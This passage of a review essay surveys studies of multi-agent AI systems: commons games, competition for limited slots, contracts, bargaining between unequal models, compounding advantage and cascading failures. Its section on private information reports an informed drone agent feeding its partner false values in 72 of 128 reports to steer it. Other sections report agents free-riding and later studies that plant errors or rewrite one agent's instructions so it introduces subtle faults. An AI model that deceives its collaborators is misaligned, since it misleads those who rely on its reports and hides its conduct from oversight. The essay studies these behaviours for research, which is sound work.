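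Guo and colleagues first ran eight models in uniform teams, with three episodes per model and game. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games. In OpenCleanup, the work became concentrated in fewer agents over time for nearly every model. Guo and colleagues measured this with the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σ s_i², where s_i is agent i's share of the waste cleared. It is 5 when all five agents clear the same amount and 1 when one agent clears everything.

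A fall in this number can mean either a sensible division of labour or free-riding, so they also looked at total cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B kept both cleaning and earnings high. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less. Some agents in these teams had noted after a good trial that they could leave the cleaning to others.

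No team made up of a single model kept the orchard alive for a full trial of OpenHarvest. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest because its agents waited for apples to regrow. The table shows the five models that later played together.

| Model, in a team of its own copies | Apples eaten at their most valuable stage | Points per apple | Points per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
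| GPT-6-Sol | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46% | 0.69 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 37% | 0.63 | 8.6 |

By the end, all five knew between 72 and 78 per cent of the apples' values, so Claude Opus 5.5 stood out for how it used what it knew.

Guo and colleagues then put one agent of each of these five models into the same game, again for three episodes. In OpenHarvest, the score of Claude Opus 5.5 fell to the level of the others, and the orchard died as early as it had when each of the other models played only with its own copies. Some of those models scored slightly higher than they had in those single-model games. Claude Opus 5.5 still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving any to regrow, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others". If it kept its lead in points per apple, it must have eaten fewer apples than its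 rivals.

In the mixed team in OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work from trial to trial, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. Claude Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most. The mixed team collected more apples than any uniform team except that of Claude Opus 5.5.

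Olson's argument fits OpenCleanup but not OpenHarvest. An agent that cleans the river benefits even if nobody else helps, whereas a rival can eat any apple that an agent leaves hanging. Guo and colleagues tested these incentives by having GPT-6-Luna play selfish and public-spirited roles in varying proportions. In OpenHarvest, a selfish agent always earned more than a public-spirited one facing the same partners. In OpenCleanup, one public-spirited agent among four selfish ones earned more than an agent in an entirely selfish team, because without cleaning there were no apples. That makes the OpenCleanup team a privileged group in Olson's sense. Claude Opus 5.5 may have kept cleaning because it was the best choice available to it, rather than out of generosity.

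Guo and colleagues conclude that a single cooperative agent can sustain the public good, which is more than these runs show. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that three of the other four agents were also working on the river. They turned dark waste into lighter waste, and Claude Opus 5.5 mostly did the final step of clearing it away. The cleaning measure for the uniform teams counts only that final step. If the mixed team's shares use the same measure, they overstate how much of the work Claude Opus 5.5 did.

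The mixed runs don't isolate ability either, because the highest-scoring model was also the most restrained. An equally skilled agent that never held back might have finished well ahead. OpenHarvest also differs from the GovSim fishery in several ways at once. In the fishery, the restrained agents were in the majority, saw every catch and could talk. In the orchard, one restrained agent faced four others without any of these advantages. Talk alone may not be enough, since agents can misread one another's announcements, as the lone Llama diner seems to have done.

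### Competing for a limited number of slots

More able agents could also make a shortage worse without any of them exploiting another. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decided whether to request one of C slots, such as places at a charging station. If no more than C agents made a request, those that did scored +1 and the rest −1. If more than C did, the scores were reversed.

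The agents ran six language models, one of them twice. All were tiny by current standards, at 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model read the recent numbers of requests as a string of digits and predicted the next one. Software then used the true capacity to turn that forecast into p_LLM, the probability that demand would fit. An agent with disposition p made a request with probability

p·p_LLM + (1 − p)(1 − p_LLM).

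An agent with p = 1 therefore followed its model's forecast, and one with p = 0 did the opposite. In some versions, the agents' p changed over time as they learned. In the most elaborate version, they also formed groups with agents of similar disposition.

Johnson found that when there were slots for fewer than about half of the agents, combining different models with learning caused more overload than the simplest version did. With more slots, the combination brought overload close to zero. Forming groups lessened the harm when slots were scarce and slightly reduced the benefit when they were plentiful. The crossover stayed near one half in populations of 11 and 15 agents.

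The study varied how different the agents were but did not rank them by ability, so it concerns diversity rather than inequality. The comparison also depends on an unusual baseline. Johnson describes the simplest version as identical models, but each agent in it makes requests at random with probability C/7. This builds the right access rate into the baseline, while agents in the other versions never learn the capacity or the size of the group.

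The same crossover appears in a calculation where the agents only toss coins. The table shows the chance that requests exceed slots when all seven agents use the baseline's biased coin and when they all use a fair coin.

| Slots | Biased coin (C/7) | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

If about half the agents in a group request a resource regardless of its capacity, they will overload a small resource but rarely a large one. Johnson's most elaborate groups behaved much like this. With one slot, they overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds. With plenty of slots, only three or four agents made a request, so the groups avoided overload partly by leaving capacity unused. Johnson, who co-founded a consultancy on deploying AI, advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations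 to run identical cheap software. That advice holds only if the software makes requests at the right rate, and a mixed group with better information might do equally well.

With one slot, the agents that followed their forecasts won 84 per cent of rounds even though the group failed. But holding back counted as a win whenever the system overloaded, so an agent that never requested the slot would have won 91.5 per cent. The winners mostly won by holding back when too many others made requests, rather than by capturing the slot.

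Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, come closer to testing the effect of ability. They used the same scoring rule with groups of three or four agents running commercial models, and told the agents the capacity and the group's size. Groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and groups of smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. Agents deciding by flipping suitably biased coins would overload it in 26 to 31 per cent. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents which reason alike from the same history tend to act at the same moment. They also warn that other conditions differed between the runs, so model size may not explain the gap. Even if it does, the study compares groups of different ability, and inequality within a group could reduce overloading if it made the agents less alike.

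### Contracts between unequal agents

Olson thought many groups needed selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Agents could create these by signing contracts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested contracts and several other mechanisms in four games where everyone gains from cooperation but selfish players have reason not to cooperate.

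In one of the games, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. A player that defects alone earns 3, and its partner earns 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

Each agent wrote and proposed a contract, all of them voted, and each then accepted or rejected the winner before playing. For comparison, Tewolde and colleagues also let agents design a mediator, which plays on behalf of those that delegate to it and can, for example, cooperate only if everyone has delegated. In the table, a score of 0 is what a player earns when everyone defects, and 1 is what it earns when everyone cooperates. Scores are averaged over the four games and all combinations of models.

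| Model | No mechanism | Mediator | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Contracts recovered about 80 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7 per cent with no mechanism. They helped every model, including GPT-4o, the weakest, but widened the gap between the best and worst scores from 0.28 to 0.69. Both versions of Gemini earned more than they would have if everyone had cooperated, which they could do only at the others' expense. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 as sometimes too nice under contracts, although its score varied widely between games.

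An able agent can carry the others in these games, because one well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. Every participant usually approved at least one proposal. Weaker models wrote worse proposals in some games, but they could still benefit by voting for a better one and accepting it.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. Under contracts, the average score rose from 0.80 to almost 1. Part of that rise comes from weaker models disappearing from the population, so it is weak evidence about a group that has to keep them, such as one whose members belong to different companies.

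Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be a stable outcome among rational agents under a contract, but it isn't guaranteed, because everyone rejecting the contract and defecting remains stable too. Their games make enforcement easy, because each agent acts once, the actions are visible and the payments are automatic. Enforcing a contract in an orchard like the one in OpenHarvest would require an observer who could see the whole orchard and record who stripped each patch, and a way to make those agents pay.

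## Unequal information and bargaining skill, and whether an advantage grows

Agents without a contract often bargain over how to divide a resource, and the more skilful or better-informed one may get the better price. If an agent can also use its gains to become stronger, a small advantage could grow into a monopoly.

Suppose a supplier's agent can make a part for 40 dollars and a purchaser's agent would pay up to 120. Any price in between leaves both better off. At a price of p, the supplier gains p − 40 and the purchaser gains 120 − p, so the joint gain is 80 whatever the price. With cost c and a highest acceptable price m, the supplier's share of the joint gain is

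(p − c)/(m − c).

Haggling over the price changes only how the agents split the joint gain. The gain itself shrinks if they fail to agree, agree on the wrong quantity, or take so long that the delay harms them.

An uneven split does not prove that one side bargained better. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two sides take turns making offers, and side i values a dollar received one round later at only δ_i dollars today. If both reason perfectly, the side that proposes first, side 1, gets

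(1 − δ_2)/(1 − δ_1 δ_2)

of the joint gain. With δ_1 = 0.9 and δ_2 = 0.4, that is 94 per cent. If the two values are swapped, it is 16 per cent. The patient side has more leverage because waiting costs it less, not because it is cleverer.

### A market with two grades of agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people get worse deals when a weaker model bargains for them. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then had a budget of $100 and traded with the other agents in a chat channel for a week, without consulting the employee.

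Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only run A was real, with employees exchanging the goods after their agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. Everyone in run A had the stronger model, so nobody lost real money by having a weaker one. The comparisons between models depend on the simulated deals in the other runs.

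| Measure | Data | Estimated effect of having Opus | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals completed | Runs B and C | 2.07 more | 0.001 | 0.9 to 3.3 |
| Chance of selling an item | Runs B and C | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 | −0.2 to 13.5 |
| Price of an item sold by Opus in one run and Haiku in the other | 44 items in runs B and C | $3.64 higher | 0.011 | $0.90 to $6.40 |
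| Price when selling | All 782 deals in the four runs | $2.68 higher | 0.030 | $0.30 to $5.10 |
| Price when buying | All 782 deals in the four runs | $2.45 lower | 0.015 | $0.50 to $4.40 |

The ranges are approximate and derived from the p-values. They are wide, but even the smaller price effects are large relative to the median price of 12 dollars. Opus sold one seller's broken bicycle for 65 dollars, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for 38. Anthropic cautions that the last two estimates may be too high if Opus agents also found better opportunities to trade.

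A higher price moves money from buyer to seller, so these price effects change only how the joint gain is divided. The Opus agents' extra deals may not have increased the joint gain either, because Haiku agents might otherwise have made those deals. The three simulated runs produced 596 deals, or about 199 each, compared with 186 in the real market. Unless run D had unusually many deals, the markets with weaker agents produced at least as many as the real one.

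Participants did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, but the sample is too small to conclude that people were equally satisfied.

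Telling agents to bargain aggressively did not help sellers either. Those who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1 and could easily be due to chance. The participants were colleagues trading in a friendly market, and both models came from the company that ran the study, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other markets.

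### What a more capable model adds

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a sale in which the contract affects the joint gain as well as its division. A supplier makes each unit for 30 dollars, and a retailer sells it for 60. The retailer's agent knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the supplier's agent knows only that both are equally likely. They bargain for up to ten rounds over a quantity q and a total payment T. Their expected profits are

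- retailer: 60 × expected sales − T
- supplier: T − 30q

T cancels out when the two are added, so it affects only how the joint gain is divided, while q determines the size of that gain. If demand is high, ordering 80 units creates a gain of about $2,160, and ordering 60 creates about $1,795.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the most capable tier achieved 98.9 per cent of the largest possible joint gain, the middle tier 96.4 per cent and the lowest tier 91.0 per cent. In 19.2 per cent of negotiations, agents in the lowest tier agreed to contracts that lost money for one side, despite instructions to refuse them, while agents in the top tier never did.

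Capability is linked to joint gain in these results, but less strongly than the tier averages suggest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model in the lowest tier that could reason at length before answering, reached 98.7 per cent, compared with 84.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 89.8 for Qwen2.5-14B. Stronger models also took more rounds to agree. After Liang and Xu subtracted the assumed cost of delay, the top tier kept 65.3 per cent of the possible gain and the lowest 65.4. They attribute 66 per cent of the explained variation in joint gain to capability, but all the factors they included explained only 7 per cent of the total variation.

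They conclude that more capable models create more value, but that a model's provider is a better predictor of who gets it. When models bargained with their own copies, the buyer received an average of 70 per cent of the gain with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50 per cent with Google's and 40 per cent with OpenAI's. But copies are equally capable, so these runs can't show whether a stronger agent takes more from a weaker one. Testing that requires pairs of different models, and the table gives the first model's share of the gain in each pair.

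| Pair | First model buying | First model selling | Average of both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 64.8% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro against Qwen3-Max | 79.0% | 38.8% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro against GPT-5.2 | 54.3% | 57.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.2 against Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 40.9% | 53.7% |

Only the first pair combines models from different tiers. GPT-5.2 took more than the weaker model from its family in both roles, and the joint gain did not change significantly, which agrees with Project Deal. GPT-5.2 also held out longer as a seller. Its average lead is about as large as the largest lead between models from different providers.

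In Liang and Xu's experiment, Qwen3-Max was weak as a seller and lost to two other top-tier models, which shows that models in the same tier can bargain very differently. Liang and Xu cite this weakness as evidence that a provider's bargaining style can override capability, but evidence for that would be a top-tier model losing to a lower-tier model from another provider.

### Leverage that agents leave unused

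The instructions in those negotiations also stated both sides' values of δ, which affected the division more than the choice of model did. In pairs from different providers, the buyer received 80.6 per cent of the gain when the buyer was the patient side and 46.1 per cent when the seller was. Perfect reasoners would have given the buyer about 91 and 13 per cent respectively, so the models used only part of their leverage.

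Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found that agents used leverage even less when it was described in words. Four small OpenAI models each bargained with a copy of themselves over the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People in the basic version of this task typically settled halfway, at $230,000. The researchers then rewrote the instructions to make one side either strong, with good alternatives and no hurry, or weak, with no good alternatives and in a hurry. The table shows median prices in thousands of dollars for the runs in which the agents also had details of the house.

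| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less. Only GPT-4.1-mini's result as a buyer fits this pattern. With o4-mini, the opposite was true for both sellers and buyers.

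However, the new instructions left each side's price limit unchanged. In bargaining theory, a seller with another serious buyer should refuse offers that a desperate seller would accept, but both sellers in this experiment had the same minimum of 225,000. The models may have treated the rest of the instructions as background. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but four small models that never faced one another are weak evidence for that. Their results do show that an agent given a strong position won't necessarily use it.

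### Knowing the other side's limit

An agent may also have better information than its counterpart. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, a supplier and a purchaser each proposed a price for up to ten rounds, and a deal closed when the prices matched. The supplier's cost and the purchaser's limit were 40 and 120 dollars in one set of runs and 70 and 150 in the other, so the joint gain was always 80. Apart from its own cost, the supplier knew one of four things:

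1. nothing more, in the control version;
2. a hint that the purchaser was in a hurry;
3. confirmation of the hurry, and that the purchaser had no other supplier;
4. all of this and the purchaser's exact limit.

Each version ran three times. The supplier's share of the gain was highest when it knew the purchaser's exact limit, at 56 per cent in the first set (a price of about 85 dollars) and 68 per cent in the second (about 124 dollars). In the first set, a supplier that knew the purchaser would pay up to 120 dollars could have held out for nearly all of the gain, but it took only a little over half.

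The effect did not grow steadily with the supplier's information. The hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first set and raised it in the second. With the third level of information, the agents in the second set almost never reached a deal. Failing to deal was the worst outcome for the pair because they lost the whole gain of 80, whereas a high price only moved part of the gain to the supplier. The share is defined only for completed deals, so it does not reflect this loss.

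Three runs per version are too few to establish such a pattern. The purchaser's situation also seems to have changed between versions, since the detailed descriptions give the purchaser a deadline in the second and no alternative supplier in the third. The supplier may therefore have gained from the purchaser's weaker position as well as from knowing about it.

Another simulation in the paper shows an agent using private information without reducing the joint gain. Two drones explored a map, and only one could see what each cell was worth. Both were told to put the team's score first and their own second. The informed drone gave its partner false values in 72 of 128 reports. In the one run the paper describes in full, it took a cell worth 2 in every round and steered its partner to one worth 1. The available cells were worth −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the team still earned the maximum of 3 each time.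 As with the kings who misreported the size of the pool in SovSim, the lies mainly affected how the gains were divided, and checking the team's score alone would not have revealed them.

### When a lead grows

A share of 56 or 59 per cent is far from a monopoly. Whether it becomes one depends on how much an agent's present share helps it in the next round. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a rule for contests in 1980 under which a contestant's chance of winning is proportional to its effort raised to a power. As an illustration, suppose that two agents put everything they have into each round and divide the next round's resources by the same rule. If one agent's share is now s, its next share is

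s^a / (s^a + (1 − s)^a).

Each round therefore raises the ratio of the two shares to the power a. The table shows what happens to an agent that starts with 55 per cent against 45. The figures illustrate the rule and are not measurements of any AI system.

| a | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 54.5% | 53.0% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
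| 1.1 | 55.5% | 58.0% | 62.7% |
| 1.5 | 57.5% | 82.1% | over 99.9% |

Any lead grows if a is above 1, even one that came from luck, while the agents converge if a is below 1. But the rule treats the agents as equally able apart from what they hold. Suppose they start level but one is permanently more able, which multiplies the ratio by a further 55/45 each round. With a = 1, its share is 73 per cent after five rounds and 88 per cent after ten. With a = 0.5, its share settles at about 60 per cent. A lasting difference in ability can therefore produce a monopoly even when a is exactly 1.

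### Whether AI agents' gains compound

An advantage compounds only if stronger agents gain more and those gains make them stronger. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns of a "dangerous feedback loop" in which wealth buys better agents and better agents bring in more wealth. It cites early negotiation studies to support the claim that stronger agents gain more, but presents the full loop as a risk. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) predicts a similar loop for large pools of capital, but acknowledges that whether larger pools earn higher returns has been an open empirical question. Sharp and colleagues also leave the outcome open, because cheaper computation could help newcomers compete.

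The bargaining experiments test whether unequal agents get unequal results, but not whether an advantage grows. In Project Deal, all participants had the same starting budget and nobody could use profits to buy a better model. Anthropic only raises the question of whether advantages compound. The simulated queue for a graphics processor let agents spend an early bonus on more computation, but each agent had only two stages to run, so a lead had no time to build up.

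*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) provides the closest evidence on whether an advantage grows. In its simulated market, agents bid for jobs or skip a round to train. A platform favours agents with low prices and good reputations. An agent's reputation changes with the quality of its work, so doing well can help it win more jobs later.

Chiu and colleagues first ran the market with 100 agents that acted at random. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one agent has everything. The coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, because agents had a separate reputation for each type and could find their own niches. They say that a single agent can dominate when there is only one type of job and agents can take on many jobs at once. But the coefficient would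 also be 0.70 if 30 of the 100 agents shared all the work equally, so the average market was concentrated but not a monopoly.

In a further experiment, eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for 100 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B won 15.0 per cent of the market and GPT-5 won 14.2 per cent, compared with an equal share of 10 per cent. This is weak evidence against monopoly, because the market offered 16 jobs per round and no agent could take more than three (19 per cent), which practically excluded one. The shares are also averages over the whole run, so they do not show whether the leaders pulled further ahead.

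Reputation did not explain who led either. GPT-5's average reputation was 2.80 out of 5, lower than most of its rivals', while one of the fixed strategies had 3.33 and won only 5.2 per cent of the market. GPT-OSS-120B led mainly by bidding low, at 55 per cent of the posted budget in its winning bids. Unlike money, reputation in this market has an upper limit and old successes fade, because it tracks the quality of recent work. A test of whether an advantage compounds would have to let agents spend their earnings on better models or more computation, remove the limit on jobs, and compare each agent's share early and late in the run.

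### Fixed budgets and resets

A fixed budget breaks the loop because what an agent can spend no longer depends on what it has earned. If two agents receive equal budgets in every round and one has the lasting 55/45 advantage from the earlier example, its share stays at 55 per cent. Resetting shares periodically is less strict, and its effect depends on how often the resets happen. With a = 1.5 and a return to 55/45 after every fifth round, the leader's share climbs to 82 per cent before each reset and averages 68 per cent. Resetting after every round would hold it at 57.5 per cent.

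A reset removes only the advantages that the group can take back. Refilling everyone's credits each morning does not erase what an agent has learned about its rivals or the reputation it has built. Equal budgets can also be wasteful when agents differ in productivity, as in the model by Hauser and colleagues. A group could avoid some of that waste by setting budgets according to measured skill, as long as an agent's past winnings did not raise its next budget.

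Other remedies target the difference in skill. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to give everyone a basic level of service and to have agents deal only with others of similar capability, though it says an easy solution is unlikely. Anthropic's estimates give some support to pairing similar agents. If the estimated seller and buyer effects simply add up, two Haiku agents would settle within about 25 cents of the price two Opus agents would agree on. But people with weaker agents would have fewer trading partners, and two weak agents could still agree to a contract that loses money for one of them, as two copies of GPT-4o-mini often did.

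Who could impose such rules depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations agree on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can reset its own agents' budgets at any time. Several organisations would first have to agree that the most successful among them should give up its lead. In an open environment, nobody can stop an owner from spending an agent's earnings on a better model.

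## System failure when the agent that others depend on fails

A group comes to depend on an agent that does most of its work or directs the other agents. The degree of dependence is how far the group's output falls when that agent fails and the others compensate as best they can. An agent fails if it stops, or if it keeps working but gets things wrong. A straggler, which is only slow, has not failed, because it delays the others but the work still gets finished.

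An agent that others depend on can cause the whole group to fail in three ways. If it stops running, the group loses the work it did itself. If it also told the others what to do, the group loses coordination. If it keeps running but makes mistakes, it can pass them on to the others. A coding team whose coordinator goes offline loses both the coordinator's own work and its instructions to the other agents. If the coordinator instead misreads the specification, every agent on the team may write sound code for the wrong product.

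### Lost capacity

Suppose five agents with a total capacity of 150 units a day face a load of 100, and any agent can take over any other's work. If each has a capacity of 30, the group can lose one agent and still handle the load with 120, but losing two leaves it with only 90. If one agent has a capacity of 90 and the other four have 15 each, the group can lose three small agents and still have 105. If it loses the large one, it has only 60 and can't handle the load.

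The table shows how often each group falls short of the load when a given number of agents fail, chosen at random.

| Agents that fail | Five equal agents | One large and four small |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 20% |
| 2 | always | 40% |
| 3 | always | 60% |
| 4 | always | always |

Inequality therefore protects this group against most combinations of two failures and creates a single failure that it cannot survive. Which group is safer depends on how often agents fail. If each agent is down with probability q, independently of the rest, the chances of falling short are

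- equal group: 1 − (1 − q)⁵ − 5q(1 − q)⁴
- unequal group: q + (1 − q)q⁴

When q is 1 per cent, the equal group falls short 0.1 per cent of the time and the unequal group 1 per cent. When q is 10 per cent, the equal group falls short 8.1 per cent of the time and the unequal group 10.0 per cent. When q is above about 13 per cent, the equal group falls short more often, because several agents are often down at once and the unequal group, with most of its capacity in one agent, is less affected by losing the others.

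A more able agent may also be more reliable, but it could be down only about 0.1 per cent of the time for its group to fall short as rarely as five equal agents that are each down 1 per cent of the time. The unequal group's shortfall is also larger. It completes 60 units of work without its large agent, while the equal group completes 90 with two agents down.

All this assumes that work can move freely between agents, but often an agent has to reassign it. Suppose a sixth agent only assigns work. Losing it removes no capacity, yet output may fall to zero once the workers finish their current tasks. That agent need not be skilled, since the group depends on its position. Skill matters when only the large agent can do certain tasks, because the others can't take over those tasks even if they have spare capacity.

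### Networks with hubs

In much larger groups, a few agents may have very many connections and most only a few. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) generated two kinds of network with the same number of nodes and links, one where every node had roughly the same number of links and one where a few hubs had very many. They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured how easily the remaining nodes could still reach one another.

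Random removal hardly affected the network with hubs, because most of the nodes it removed had few links. Removing the hubs soon broke that network into fragments. In the even network, which nodes were removed made little difference. Maps of the Internet and of part of the World Wide Web behaved like the network with hubs.

The five-agent example has the same asymmetry on a small scale, with two important differences. First, one in five random failures hits the large agent, whereas in a network of thousands a random failure rarely hits a hub. Adding minor nodes reduces the share of failures that hit a hub, but a hub that is down 1 per cent of the time is still down that often. Second, large networks have many hubs, which helps them withstand the failure of one, while a team with one coordinator has no other hub.

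Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, applied the same test to Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They collected 1.54 million comments and 39,924 accounts, and linked two accounts if one had commented on the other's post. They then calculated how large the biggest connected part of the network would be, relative to its original size, if some accounts disappeared.

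| Accounts removed | At random | Those that received comments from the most accounts | Those that commented on the most accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

After a random fifth of the accounts was removed, nearly all the remaining accounts were still connected. Removing the busiest commenters did far more damage than removing the most popular accounts, probably because many quiet accounts then lost their last link. At least a quarter of accounts never wrote a comment, so their only links were comments they had received, while a single account wrote about 121,000 comments, or 8 per cent of the total.

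However, the links represent comments and don't show that any account relied on another to finish a task. The effects of removing accounts were also calculated on a fixed network, while real accounts might have found new contacts. Sodano and colleagues measured activity and position, not ability, and did not establish why some agents are so much more active than others. Their results are good evidence that a large population of agents can become highly centralised, but weak evidence about what would stop working if its hubs failed.

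### Overload that spreads

Losing a hub does more harm when its work lands on agents that cannot carry it. In the model of Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, traffic takes the shortest route between every pair of nodes, and a node's load L is the number of routes that pass through it. Each node can handle somewhat more than its normal load, up to

C = (1 + α)L,

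where α is the safety margin. When a node fails, its traffic takes other routes. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails too, which shifts more traffic, and so on until no node is overloaded.

Motter and Lai found that losing one node with a very large load could disable almost the entire network, while random failures rarely did so. On a map of the power grid of the western United States, removing heavily loaded nodes set off cascades, but removing the nodes with the most links did not. Counting an agent's contacts may therefore miss the agent whose failure would do the most damage. For example, an agent with modest capabilities that holds the only password to a database could have few contacts but handle a great deal of traffic.

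The unequal group of five shows how a cascade makes a failure worse. Suppose each agent normally works at two thirds of its capacity, so the large one handles 60 units and each small one handles 10. If the large one fails, its 60 units pass to four agents that can each take only 5 more. If these agents leave the excess undone, the group still completes 60 of its 100 units. If overloaded agents crash, it completes none. A group of equal agents would collapse in this way only after a second failure, when the three remaining agents, each with a capacity of 30, would face about 33 units each.

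Turning work away can stop the collapse. In *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* (2004), Motter proposed switching off selected nodes and links after the first failure, before the overload spreads, which sharply reduced the size of the cascade in his model. The equivalent for the five agents would be to refuse 40 units of work immediately and keep the four small agents running at their limit.

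Hubs can also hold back a different kind of cascade, in which a node fails once a certain share of its neighbours has failed. A hub with a hundred neighbours fails only after many of them have, so it rarely passes on a small disturbance. *Simultaneous Degradation of Percolation and Cascade Robustness Under Targeted Hub Removal* (2026) shows that removing hubs therefore both weakens the network's connections and lets these cascades spread more easily. An agent could protect a team in the same way if it weighed many colleagues' reports before acting, instead of acting on any single report.

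### Errors passed on to others

An agent that keeps working but makes mistakes can do harm for longer than one that stops, because a stopped agent is easy to notice, while other agents treat the faulty agent's output as sound. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many agents had adopted it after each message. In teams organised as a chain, the error spread one agent at a time.

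Errors spread faster when several agents repeat them. If an agent has a 30 per cent chance of accepting an error from any one other agent, and three others repeat it independently, the chance that it accepts the error is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent. A coordinator that sends instructions to every worker can expose the whole team to an error in one step.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how much one faulty agent harms teams with different structures. They took six existing multi-agent systems and made one agent in each faulty. In some runs, they rewrote the agent's instructions to make it introduce subtle errors. In others, software replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences in each of its messages with wrong ones. The other agents did not know about the fault. The tasks were writing code, solving trick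 arithmetic problems, translating, and judging texts. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed.

| Structure | How the agents work together | Faulty agent | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | The one writing the code or solution | 23.7% |
| Flat | All discuss the work as equals | An assistant or programmer | 10.5% |
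| Hierarchical | A higher agent judges the work of others | A debater or solver | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that hierarchies are the most resilient. The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of fault, but the exact figures are less certain because the paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchies (12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the two kinds of fault). The type of task also affected the results. Losses were 22.6 per cent in coding and only 4.7 per cent in translation, and one of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only coding.

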